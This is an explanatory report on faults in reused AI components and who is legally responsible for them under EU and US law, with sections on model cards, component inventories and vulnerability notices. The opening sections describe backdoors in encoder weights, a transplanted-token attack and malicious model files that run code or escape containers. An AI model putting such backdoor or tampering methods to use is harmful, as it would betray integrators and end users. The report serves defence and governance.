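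| Encoder weights | The backdoor in LLaVA | Answers about images with the trigger | Replace the encoder |
| Vocabulary entry | The transplanted token | The recipient's answers | Reject the new entry |

Refusing to run a repository author's code may not be enough to protect a user's machine. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports that three flaws in diffusers, a library for image-generating models, let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

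Malicious code in a pretrained component can harm an integrator as soon as the integrator's software loads the component, even if the component never goes into a product. A backdoor in the weights has no effect until someone presents the trigger, and it mainly harms the product's users. Malware scanners look for code, so they are unlikely to find a backdoor in the weights.

### What hashes, signatures and safe formats prove

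A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one number in an encoder's weights changes the hash. An integrator that hashes its copy of CLIP and compares the result with a hash from OpenAI can therefore detect any tampering since OpenAI calculated its hash, including the kinds of backdoor described above. A hash from the download page is weaker evidence, because an attacker who controls that page can publish the hash of the altered file.

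A digital signature adds evidence of origin. The maker signs the file with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the private key's holder signed this exact file. This protects against impostors, but an attacker can validly sign a malicious model under their own name.

Saraf and Balassiano advise integrators to request a specific saved version of a model instead of whatever is currently published under its name. An impostor's repository would not normally contain that version, so the download would fail. They also recommend that integrators keep a checked copy in their own storage.

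Safe file formats prevent only some kinds of tampering. Safetensors, a common format for weights, stores numbers and descriptions of them but no executable code. Its loader also rejects files with unexplained extra data, so an attacker can't append a program as in the GGUF files. But the chat template is in a separate file, and Düzgün notes that attackers can alter it in the same way. Code supplied with the weights is also dangerous if the user allows it to run.

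Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also recommend sandboxed loaders, which limit what a malicious file can reach. On Vertex AI, the Unit 42 researchers gained access only to a container with limited reach. But the attacker behind the fake Qwen2 models later published a version that could escape from a container and take over the main server.

None of these checks shows that a model behaves well. A backdoored encoder is still a valid safetensors file, and only its weights differ from those of a clean one. OpenAI's original CLIP would pass every check despite its gender skew and vulnerability to manipulated images.

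The maker's signature stops applying once an integrator fine-tunes, merges or transplants a component, because the result is a new file with a new hash. The integrator can sign the new file and record its sources in an inventory of components. Even if both source models in the transplant attack had valid signatures, the integrator would still have to test the combined model to find the fault.

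## Who is legally responsible for a faulty component

If an integrator's testing misses a fault in a component, most of the legal responsibility in the EU falls on the integrator, because it chose the component and sold the product under its own name. The component's maker may also be liable if it sold the component commercially, but a maker that only publishes a component under an open licence has few duties. In the United States, the two leading cases do not settle whether such a maker is liable. Product liability law compensates people for injuries and damaged property, but not for discrimination.

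Suppose a company in Lyon builds a résumé-screening tool on a small, openly licensed embedding model such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and sells the tool to employers in Europe and the United States. The company is the integrator. An employer that uses the tool is a deployer, the EU's term for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. Suppose also that the embedding model gives lower scores to résumés with certain names, as Wilson and Caliskan found with larger models, so an applicant misses a shortlist.

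### The integrator's duties under the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) explain that a system can qualify through its role in a regulated product, such as a medical device, or through a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as filtering job applications or evaluating candidates. Some systems with a listed use aren't considered high-risk because they perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but this exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, as a tool that scores applicants almost certainly does.

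The Act places most duties for high-risk systems on the "provider", the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Lyon company is the provider of the screening tool even though it did not train the embedding model. It must manage risks, examine its data for bias, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also assess the tool against these requirements before selling it, monitor it afterwards and correct faults. These duties have no exception for faults that began in someone else's component.

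The employer has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants that it uses the tool. An employer that does all this is not responsible under the Act for how the embedding model measures similarity.

The rules on data are hard to apply to a reused component. Article 10 sets quality standards for the data that developers use to train, validate and test a high-risk system, and requires a check for biases that could lead to discrimination. The Lyon company did not choose the embedding model's training text and may not be able to examine all of it. But it can assemble test résumés and compare the results for different groups.

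Such tests may require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets providers of high-risk systems process this data to detect and correct bias if other data would not suffice and strict safeguards are in place. It gives makers of other AI models, including the embedding model, a similar permission but states that they have no obligation to check for bias.

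None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The deadline for hiring tools was originally 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of those standards had appeared by October 2026. Under Article 111, the duties generally do not apply to a system already on the market before the relevant start date unless its design later changes significantly.

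### When another company becomes the provider

The employer can take on the provider's duties by changing the tool. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer would change the purpose of a general chat assistant by setting it up to rank applicants.

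It is less clear whether an employer would become the provider by replacing the tool's embedding model. The ranking depends on that model, so there is a good argument that replacing it is a substantial modification. In June 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, reported that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this question and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

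When a new company becomes the provider, the original provider must help it. The Omnibus specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

An integrator would find this information very useful, but the maker of an embedding model doesn't have to provide it, because the duty applies to the provider of an earlier AI *system*. The Act treats a model on its own as a component, which becomes part of a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface.

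### Written agreements with suppliers

Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI model, tool, service or component for it must sign a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. If the Lyon company paid for a proprietary embedding model, it could use this rule to ask how the model's maker had tested it.

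The rule does not apply to suppliers that offer components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The accompanying *Recital 89*, on the European Commission's website, encourages makers of open components to publish documentation such as model cards but does not require it.

An openly licensed AI model probably still qualifies for the exemption, although the Omnibus made the wording slightly ambiguous. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of supplies that need an agreement, but the exemption still mentions only tools, services, processes and components, so a strict reading could exclude models. However, the exemption refers to components "other than general-purpose AI models", and that exception would be unnecessary if models were not components.

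For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a "free and open-source licence" as one that lets anyone obtain, use, change and share the model without paying. The licence may require people to credit the source or share modified versions on similar terms, but it may not otherwise restrict use. If the same test applies to Article 25(4), which uses the same phrase, an embedding model licensed only for non-commercial use would not be exempt.

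The supplier of a reward model used only in training may not have to sign an agreement under Article 25(4). The article covers what is "used or integrated in" a high-risk system, and its wording does not make clear whether this includes such a model.

### Whether components count as general-purpose models

The Act sets separate duties for makers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and work in many different products. The Commission's guidelines treat it as an indication that a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

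Engineers often estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has about 22 million parameters. Even training it on a trillion tokens would take only about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1/700 of the threshold. It also produces only embeddings, so it fails both parts of the test.

Larger components can pass the compute test but fail the other. Mistral-7B, the base model behind the three embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested, has about 7.2 billion parameters and would cross the compute threshold if trained on roughly 2.3 trillion tokens. The table applies the Commission's indicators to each kind of component.

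| Component | What it produces | General-purpose model under the guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | A list of numbers | Probably not |
| CLIP's image and text encoders | Lists of numbers | Probably not |
| Tokenizer | Token numbers | No |
| Typical reward model | A single score | Probably not |
| Base model such as Mistral-7B | Text | Probably, if its training used enough compute |

The guidelines allow exceptions to these indicators. A model that doesn't meet them can still count if it is unusually general, and one that meets them may not count if it does only narrow tasks. The Commission's examples of narrow models include ones that transcribe speech, forecast weather or play chess, but none of the examples is an encoder, embedding model, tokenizer or reward model.

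A large embedding model is the most debatable case. Developers use such models for search, classification and grouping similar documents, which could count as a wide range of tasks. Recital 98 of the Act also suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general, so E5-mistral-7b-instruct might qualify. However, the Commission focuses on models that generate text, images or video, which suggests that it would not.

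GritLM-7B, another model in Wilson and Caliskan's study, can both produce embeddings and write text, so it may be a general-purpose model. Even then, its developers would probably not have a provider's duties. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to make the original.

Few fine-tuners come close to that limit. Suppose a developer turns Llama 3.1 8B into a reward model with 77,000 preference pairs, and each answer is 1,000 tokens long. One pass through the data covers about 154 million tokens. Meta trained the original on about 15 trillion tokens, so the developer would have to process a third of that, around 5 trillion, to reach the limit. If a developer can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, a fixed limit applies instead, which is a third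 of 10²³ operations for most models.

### The gap for open components

If a component counts as a general-purpose model, its maker must normally document it for integrators. The European Commission's *Article 53* page says this documentation must help integrators understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations. The Commission's *General FAQ* says it should cover the model's intended tasks, technical design, integration requirements and training data. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine makers that break these rules, but makers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

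Makers of openly licensed models don't have to provide this documentation if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to the most advanced models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk".

The table shows what the Lyon company could demand from the maker of a component in its screening tool.

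| Type of component | Written agreement under Article 25(4) | Documentation under Article 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Open embedding model | No | No |
| Proprietary embedding model | Yes | No |
| Open general-purpose model | Yes | No, unless it poses systemic risk |
| Proprietary general-purpose model | Yes | Yes |

The company has the fewest rights concerning the open embedding model, even though that model produces the ranking. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) handles complaints only about general-purpose models, so it does not cover this one. The company can inspect and test the open model freely, which it might not be able to do with a proprietary one, but it has no right to know what the maker knows about the model's faults.

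The rule for open general-purpose models may also be difficult to follow because it requires a written agreement between the integrator and the maker. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that a provider cannot sign an agreement with a supplier that it cannot identify or that does not know its component is in use. The Act also has few rules on what a supplier must obtain from its own suppliers, so the maker of E5 could have an agreement with an integrator without having one with the maker of Mistral-7B.

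Schnurr proposes that Article 25(4) should bind only suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system. Each supplier would then collect information from its own suppliers. He also suggests that the more a component affects a system's risks, the more information an integrator should be able to request. An integrator could therefore request a great deal of information about an embedding model that determines a ranking. However, limiting the duty to direct contracts would exempt makers of freely downloaded components. The proposal would reduce the duties of companies that supply components, and Schnurr wrote the paper for a research series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

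*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues for dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution to a risk, its knowledge, its control and its ability to prevent harm. The regulated organisation that uses the AI would still have the main responsibility. The research, which received funding from Microsoft, is about autonomous AI agents, but the proposal suits components well. The maker of the embedding model decided how it measures similarity and could retrain it. The Lyon company could replace the model, and it knows that employers use the model to rank people. Under the current Act, only the Lyon company has duties.

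### Product liability in the EU

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but it does not give injured people a right to compensation. That right comes from other laws, including the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. A 1985 directive still covers older products. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused their harm, but not that anyone was careless.

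Under Article 8, the manufacturer of a defective product is liable. The manufacturer of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. Suppose a delivery robot uses an image encoder that its manufacturer bought from another company. The encoder fails to register a pedestrian, and the robot injures them. The pedestrian can claim the full amount from either company. The company that pays can usually try to recover some of the money from the other, but a small software maker can protect itself by having the integrator waive this right in their contract.

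The encoder's maker has a defence if the defect came from the robot's design or from instructions that the robot's manufacturer gave it. For example, the manufacturer might have mounted the camera where it could not see the ground. Either company could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that defence. This would be difficult to argue for a weakness like CLIP's vulnerability to manipulated images, which researchers have described in many papers. An attacker's involvement does not reduce the companies' liability to the victim if a defect in the product also contributed to the harm.

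Claimants may find it hard to prove which part of an AI product failed, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect, or its link to the harm, once the claimant has shown that it is likely. This should help the pedestrian, who has no access to the encoder or the rest of the robot's software.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If the robot's manufacturer had downloaded a free encoder from a university, the pedestrian could claim from the manufacturer but normally not from the university. The directive's recitals state that a manufacturer can be liable for defects in the free software it integrates.

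Liability is harder to determine when a company gives a component away. Under the recitals, putting free software in an open repository is not in itself a commercial activity, but supplying it in exchange for money or for certain uses of personal data is. The recitals do not clearly settle whether publishing a free encoder to attract customers to paid services is commercial, so courts will have to decide.

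The rejected job applicant is unlikely to benefit from these rules. The directive provides compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Under its recitals, discrimination and purely financial loss do not by themselves create liability. The applicant would have to bring a claim under national equality law, mainly against the employer.

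Data protection law might also apply to the integrator. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a person's score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to an integrator that scores applicants on its own servers. The argument is weaker if the employer runs the software itself, and weaker still against the maker of the embedding model, which never handles the applicant's data.

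The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in claims for many types of harm, including discrimination, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) reports renewed calls for such legislation and interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about how hard it is to assign responsibility along the supply chain.

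### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has a more specific rule for security faults in the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847), which sets cybersecurity requirements for hardware and software products. From 11 December 2027, Article 13 will require manufacturers to exercise due diligence over third-party components so that these do not compromise the finished product's security. The duty explicitly covers free software that its makers did not supply commercially.

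The recitals suggest checking whether the component has the EU's CE mark, receives regular security updates, appears in a public database of known vulnerabilities, and passes further tests. Most of these checks suit ordinary software better than trained weights. A database search could find a known flaw in a program that loads models, such as Hugging Face's diffusers library, but it would not find a backdoor in an encoder's weights unless someone had already reported it.

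A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must fix it in its own product and tell whoever maintains the component. If it has written a fix, it must also share the relevant code or documentation. For example, an integrator that stopped its tokenizer from turning outsiders' text into reserved tokens might have to offer that fix to the tokenizer's maintainers, who could then pass it on to everyone else who uses it.

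Part of the regulation has applied since 11 September 2026. It requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Foundations and similar organisations that provide lasting support for commercially used open software have lighter duties and do not face fines, while people who only contribute code have no duties.

The regulation may not apply to the screening tool. It covers software that a company supplies as a product, along with any remote services the product needs to work, but generally not a service that customers use only through a website. It also deals only with security. Ranking some names lower does not make an embedding model vulnerable to attack, so the due-diligence rule would not require the Lyon company to look for this bias.

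The Omnibus confirms that a high-risk AI system covered by both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act can meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act. The system must still meet the AI Act's other requirements.

### The component parts doctrine in the United States

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, which courts have developed case by case. Many courts consult the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary by the American Law Institute that is influential but not binding. Section 5 covers businesses that sell or otherwise distribute components. Such a business can be liable for harm to people or property in two situations:

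- The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The business substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

A business that supplies a sound component is not liable just because the buyer used it badly. The commentary to section 5 adds that giving technical advice about a component does not by itself count as substantial participation.

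In Florida, a claimant could argue that the delivery robot's image encoder was itself defective if it failed on ordinary photographs of pedestrians. If the encoder worked well in daylight but the robot's manufacturer used it at night, the encoder's maker would probably be liable only if it had helped to design the robot's vision system. Publishing the weights with a page of instructions would probably not be enough.

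It is hard to say when an encoder is "defective in itself", because nobody designed CLIP for one particular robot and its error rate depends on the images it receives. Section 5 also applies only to those in the business of distributing components. A large company that publishes many free, open models might meet that description, but a student who uploads one probably would not. The rejected applicant could not rely on section 5 in any case, since discrimination does not count as an injury to a person or property under that section.

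### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A federal court in Florida considered how this doctrine applies to AI in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app in which people chat with artificial characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily, died by suicide. The founders had previously worked at Google. Garcia alleged that they had developed the underlying language model there and that Google had contributed money, staff and technology to the app.

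On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue after the defendants asked the court to dismiss it. She ruled that the app was a product for Garcia's claims to the extent that they concerned defects in its design and not the ideas its characters expressed. She also allowed the claim against Google as a component manufacturer. At that stage, it was enough for Garcia to allege that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app and that this made the app defective.

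At that point in a lawsuit, the judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Judge Conway did not decide whether Google had taken part in the app's design, whether its model was defective or whether either company had caused the death. Google denied responsibility and said it had not designed or managed the app. In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. The case ended without a trial or an appeal that could have tested the ruling.

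Other courts may find the ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. It suggests that a component maker faces more risk if it works closely with an integrator. It offers little guidance on a maker that publishes a model and has no further contact with its users, because Garcia's claim depended on Google's alleged involvement. If courts adopt this approach, a maker that helps an integrator find and fix a fault might worry about becoming liable for the product, although under the Restatement technical advice alone should not make it liable.

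### Mobley v. Workday

The American case closest to the résumé-screening example is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and received no offers. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening software discriminated by race, age and disability.

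Federal discrimination laws mainly bind employers, but they define "employer" to include an employer's agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the order of 12 July 2024 that allowed Mobley, a job applicant, to argue that Workday was such an agent. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that, if his allegations were true, employers had delegated part of their traditional hiring role to Workday by letting its software recommend some candidates and reject others. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley had applied, which suggested that no person had reviewed his application.

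The judge contrasted this with simple tools such as spreadsheets and email. An employer may filter applicants with a spreadsheet, but the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision. She rejected Mobley's alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency, since he had not alleged that it recruited workers for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those of disparate impact, which concern practices that harm a protected group more than others, even if nobody intended it.

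In May 2025, Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The group could be very large, since Workday had told the court that about 1.1 billion applications had been rejected using its software during the relevant period. The threshold for such approval is low. Neither order decided whether Workday's software discriminates or whether Workday acted as the employers' agent, and Workday denies discriminating.

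Under the reasoning in *Mobley*, an American applicant could sue the Lyon company, as the integrator, as well as the employer. The claim would be stronger if the tool rejected low-scoring applicants automatically, as Mobley said Workday's software did. If the tool only displayed similarity scores and employers chose their own cut-offs, the company could argue that it was more like a spreadsheet maker.

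The maker of the embedding model would be much harder to hold liable. The agency theory depends on an employer delegating a hiring task, and no employer delegated anything to the publisher of a general-purpose text encoder. The orders do not address component makers. An integrator that had to pay damages might try to recover the money from the maker under a contract, but open licences usually exclude warranties and liability.

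### Duties and liability by role

The table applies each rule to the screening tool, assuming that its embedding model is openly licensed, that the maker did not release it commercially, and that it isn't a general-purpose model.

| Rule | Component maker | Integrator | Deployer (the employer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties (from 2 December 2027 for hiring tools) | None | Full duties as provider | Must use and oversee the tool properly; becomes the provider if it rebrands or substantially modifies it |
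| AI Act, Article 25(4), supplier agreements (same date) | Exempt | Needs no agreement for this component | None |
| AI Act, Article 53, documentation (since 2 August 2025) | None | No right to documentation | None |
| Product Liability Directive (products marketed after 9 December 2026) | Exempt | Liable for injury or property damage, but not for discrimination alone | Normally none |
| Cyber Resilience Act (mainly from 11 December 2027) | None, or light duties for an organisation that supports open software | Must check components and fix vulnerabilities, if the tool is within scope | None |
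| US component parts doctrine | Possible if the component is defective or the maker helped to integrate it; does not cover discrimination | Ordinary product liability for the finished product; does not cover discrimination | Normally none |
| US employment discrimination law | Not addressed in *Mobley*; unlikely under its reasoning | Possible as the employer's agent | Liable as the employer |

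## What component makers and integrators know and tell each other

EU law gives the integrator most of the duties for a faulty component, but an integrator can correct only the faults it finds or hears about. The maker of an embedding model may not know that a hiring tool uses it, and the company that sells the tool may know little about how the model was trained. Companies use model cards, component inventories and vulnerability notices to share such information, but all three omit a great deal.

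### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see along its own supply chain, usually one or two steps away. Assessing a risk requires knowing how developers made a model and how people use it. Cobbe and colleagues say that in many cases nobody in the chain knows enough about both. Makers also update their models regularly, and customers may not be able to repeat their assessment each time.

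Cobbe and colleagues warned that the draft AI Act could make companies far downstream responsible for training and testing they had no part in, which might tempt those companies to promise compliance they could not deliver. The final Act added some duties for suppliers, but makers of open components are largely exempt.

Cobbe and colleagues, who write mainly about hosted services, suggest that providers could ask new customers what they plan to do, as banks do, though this would reveal only one or two steps of the chain. The maker of a free download knows even less about its users, because it has no list of customers. *Position is Power* (2025) describes a similar problem with system prompts, the standing instructions that companies give a language model. Several companies in a chain may each add a prompt and see only their own.

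### Responsibility as someone else's job

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged possible harms but almost always saw addressing them as a job for people outside their own team. Widder and Nafus call this dislocated accountability.

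One interviewee far upstream compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels. He did not know how he could prevent the harm "because I didn't make the gun". Another had built a machine-translation demo from existing components and released it openly. He expected the next engineer to know about bias and thought "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Further downstream, a technical lead at a virtual-reality company was glad that programme managers dealt with customers for him. He also worried about relying on Facebook's headset, which he compared to building on sand.

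Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that engineers can work on one without knowing the details of the rest. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but it also encourages engineers to treat the use of their part as outside their work. Some interviewees did keep in touch with users. One company offered its software both as an open download and as one that required an email address, and the interviewee preferred the second because it let the company contact its users. A component maker that has its users' email addresses would at least know whom to warn about a fault.

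The researchers found some interviewees through existing contacts and referrals, and all but one were men. The interviews are good evidence of how some engineers think about responsibility but not of how common each view is.

In July 2026, Reed and colleagues proposed dividing responsibility by contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. They give three reasons why a company may not know about a risk in the AI it uses: a supplier may keep the risk confidential, the supplier may not know about it either, or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' parts work together. Contracts can help with the first. For example, the UK's financial regulator requires firms to secure disclosure and access from companies they outsource to, and this has led suppliers to offer suitable terms. But a contract works only if the buyer knows what to ask for, and someone who downloads a free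 encoder usually has nobody to negotiate with.

If responsibility is divided by knowledge, a maker that never tests its embedding model for bias might bear less responsibility than one that tests carefully, because it would know less about the fault. The proposal would work better if it based responsibility on what companies could reasonably have found out.

### Explanations passed along a chain

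Information can also lose accuracy as companies pass it on. In their first case study, Hopkins and colleagues consider a hiring tool whose developer must explain why an applicant got their score. A local linear explanation estimates how much the score would change if each fact about the applicant changed slightly. When several companies' models produce the score, each company explains its own model, and the last company combines the explanations using the chain rule from calculus.

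If an extra year of experience raises the first model's output by 2 points, and each of those points raises the second model's score by 3, the extra year adds 6 points to the final score. If each company overestimates its own model's effect by 10 per cent, the combined estimate is 2.2 × 3.3, or 7.26, which is 21 per cent too high. With four companies' models in a chain and the same error in each, the combined estimate would be 46 per cent too high.

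Hopkins and colleagues prove a more general result for random errors. For a chain of d companies, the expected squared error of the final explanation satisfies:

final error ≤ aᵈ⁻¹ · e + b · (1 + a + … + aᵈ⁻²)

Here e is the error in the furthest-upstream company's explanation. The constants a and b depend on the sizes of the models' inputs and outputs, the noise in each explanation and limits on how strongly the models respond to changes. If a is 2 and both b and e are 1, the bound on the error is 3 for two companies and 31 for five. If a is 0.5 instead, the bound stays below 2 however long the chain gets. The bound therefore grows exponentially only when a is greater than 1.

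The researchers also ran a simulation with small neural networks and artificial data. They arranged the networks in chains and branching trees, then compared the combined explanation with one computed with access to the whole system. The two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions as the chains became longer and wider. Someone who followed the combined explanation would have had to change more about themselves to reverse the decision than someone who followed the other one.

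Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that the training conditions were "not necessarily realistic", but argue that this doesn't matter because they measured only the accuracy of the explanations. Their simulation still can't show how much accuracy explanations would lose in a real hiring tool. They also assume that the last company in the chain won't query the upstream models itself, because one explanation can take thousands of paid queries. An integrator that has downloaded all its components can run the whole chain on its own computers without paying for queries.

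### Model cards

A model card is a document published with a model that describes its purpose, training, test results and limitations. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight foundation models on Hugging Face. Of these models, 99.6 per cent had a card and 75.2 per cent had safety-specific information. However, only 183 had a keyword related to harmful bias or homogenization, and a keyword doesn't show that the maker tested for either problem.

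Many warnings were too general to act on. A model card might include a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test or the conditions in which the model failed. Component makers also rarely disclosed on the cards whether another model had supplied training data or feedback, so an integrator could not tell where a behavior came from. More popular models did not have more thorough safety documentation.

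Smaller studies found similar weaknesses. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that about 65 per cent covered safety evaluation and about 60 per cent covered bias, often superficially. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that 12 of 18 popular cards discussed intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. Less popular models probably have worse cards on average. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study of 159,000 models in which only 14 per cent disclosed their training datasets and 18 per cent gave information about bias.

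OpenAI's card for one of its large CLIP models, on Hugging Face's *clip vit large patch14* page, is unusually strict about how the model should be used. It names AI researchers as the main intended users and says that any deployed use, commercial or not, is out of scope. It advises against even experimental image search in a constrained setting unless the developer has tested the model thoroughly on relevant images with a fixed list of categories. OpenAI gives this advice because its safety assessment showed a strong need for task-specific testing.

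An integrator can follow part of this advice. A company that sorts product photographs into 40 categories can label a sample and measure CLIP's accuracy on each category. The advice is harder to apply to a search engine that accepts any query, or to a chat assistant such as LLaVA, because neither has a fixed list of categories. Integrators can comply with the general warning only by keeping CLIP out of their products. Developers have plainly put CLIP in products anyway, and a warning in a model card does not by itself bind them. Chae and colleagues note that even formal usage policies are generally unenforceable unless the licence includes them.

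### Inventories and lineage

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of the models, datasets and other parts behind an AI system. If someone finds a fault in an embedding model, a company with good inventories can quickly look up which of its products use that model.

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an open-source tool to generate inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool scores each inventory's completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.70.

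| Category | Points available | Average share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields, such as the format version | 20 | 100% |
| Basic information, such as name and licence | 20 | 81.75% |
| Links to code, papers and other sources | 10 | 68.02% |
| Information about the inventory and the model's purpose | 20 | 40% |
| Model card information, such as datasets and limitations | 30 | 19.51% |

The total score makes the models look better documented than they are, because every inventory gets 20 points for required fields that contain almost no safety information. Only 39 per cent of the inventories listed any datasets, and only 211 of the 97,940 had a description that was more than a placeholder. The score also measures whether a field has an entry, not whether the entry is correct. However, the study covers only what one tool could extract from public pages, and companies may keep better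 inventories privately.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes a trial at a large software company in which automated collection filled 40 per cent of the fields for other organisations' models. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) reports that even for ordinary software, most studies of inventory tools find errors, and different tools can give different results for the same project.

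Lineage tracing can fill in some of the missing information about how developers made a model. Ajibode and colleagues trained classifiers to predict blank entries from a model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. The classifiers identified the model type correctly 97.7 per cent of the time and the task 91.3 per cent. Adding the predicted entries increased the number of chains with every reuse method labelled from 31,795 to 131,788.

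The new labels are predictions, and an error at one step makes the whole chain misleading. The method also doesn't assess the quality of the weights, so it would not reveal a backdoor. The chains end at Hugging Face, so they don't show which products use a model.

### Vulnerability notices

For ordinary software, companies can check their inventories against public lists of known flaws. The best known is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *TAIBOM* (2025) describes CVE alongside a standard scheme for naming software, which lets a flaw notice and an inventory refer to the same component.

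Faults in trained weights are harder to describe in a notice than software flaws. A typical software notice identifies the affected versions and a version that fixes the flaw. But ordinary CLIP models are generally vulnerable to manipulated images, and the FARE repair makes them less accurate on other tasks. Whether an embedding model treats names unfairly depends partly on the résumés and job descriptions it processes. A notice about a base model may not reach people who use a fine-tuned version under another name, unless someone has recorded the connection. It is unclear how many faults in weights appear on public lists, or how many integrators act on them.

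### Replacing an encoder

Even an integrator that hears about a repaired encoder may find it difficult to install. A search product usually computes the embeddings of its documents once and stores them. If the integrator then changes the encoder, the stored embeddings and those of new queries will come from different models, and comparing them is generally meaningless.

In the earlier résumé-ranking example, the job description had the embedding (3, 4) and candidate B had (8, 15), with a similarity of 0.988. Suppose a new encoder works like the old one but rotates every embedding by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The job description's embedding is now (−4, 3), and its similarity to B's stored embedding falls to 13/85, or about 0.15. Recomputing B's embedding gives (−15, 8), and the similarity returns to 0.988. The new encoder is as good as the old one, but mixing their embeddings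 makes the ranking unreliable.

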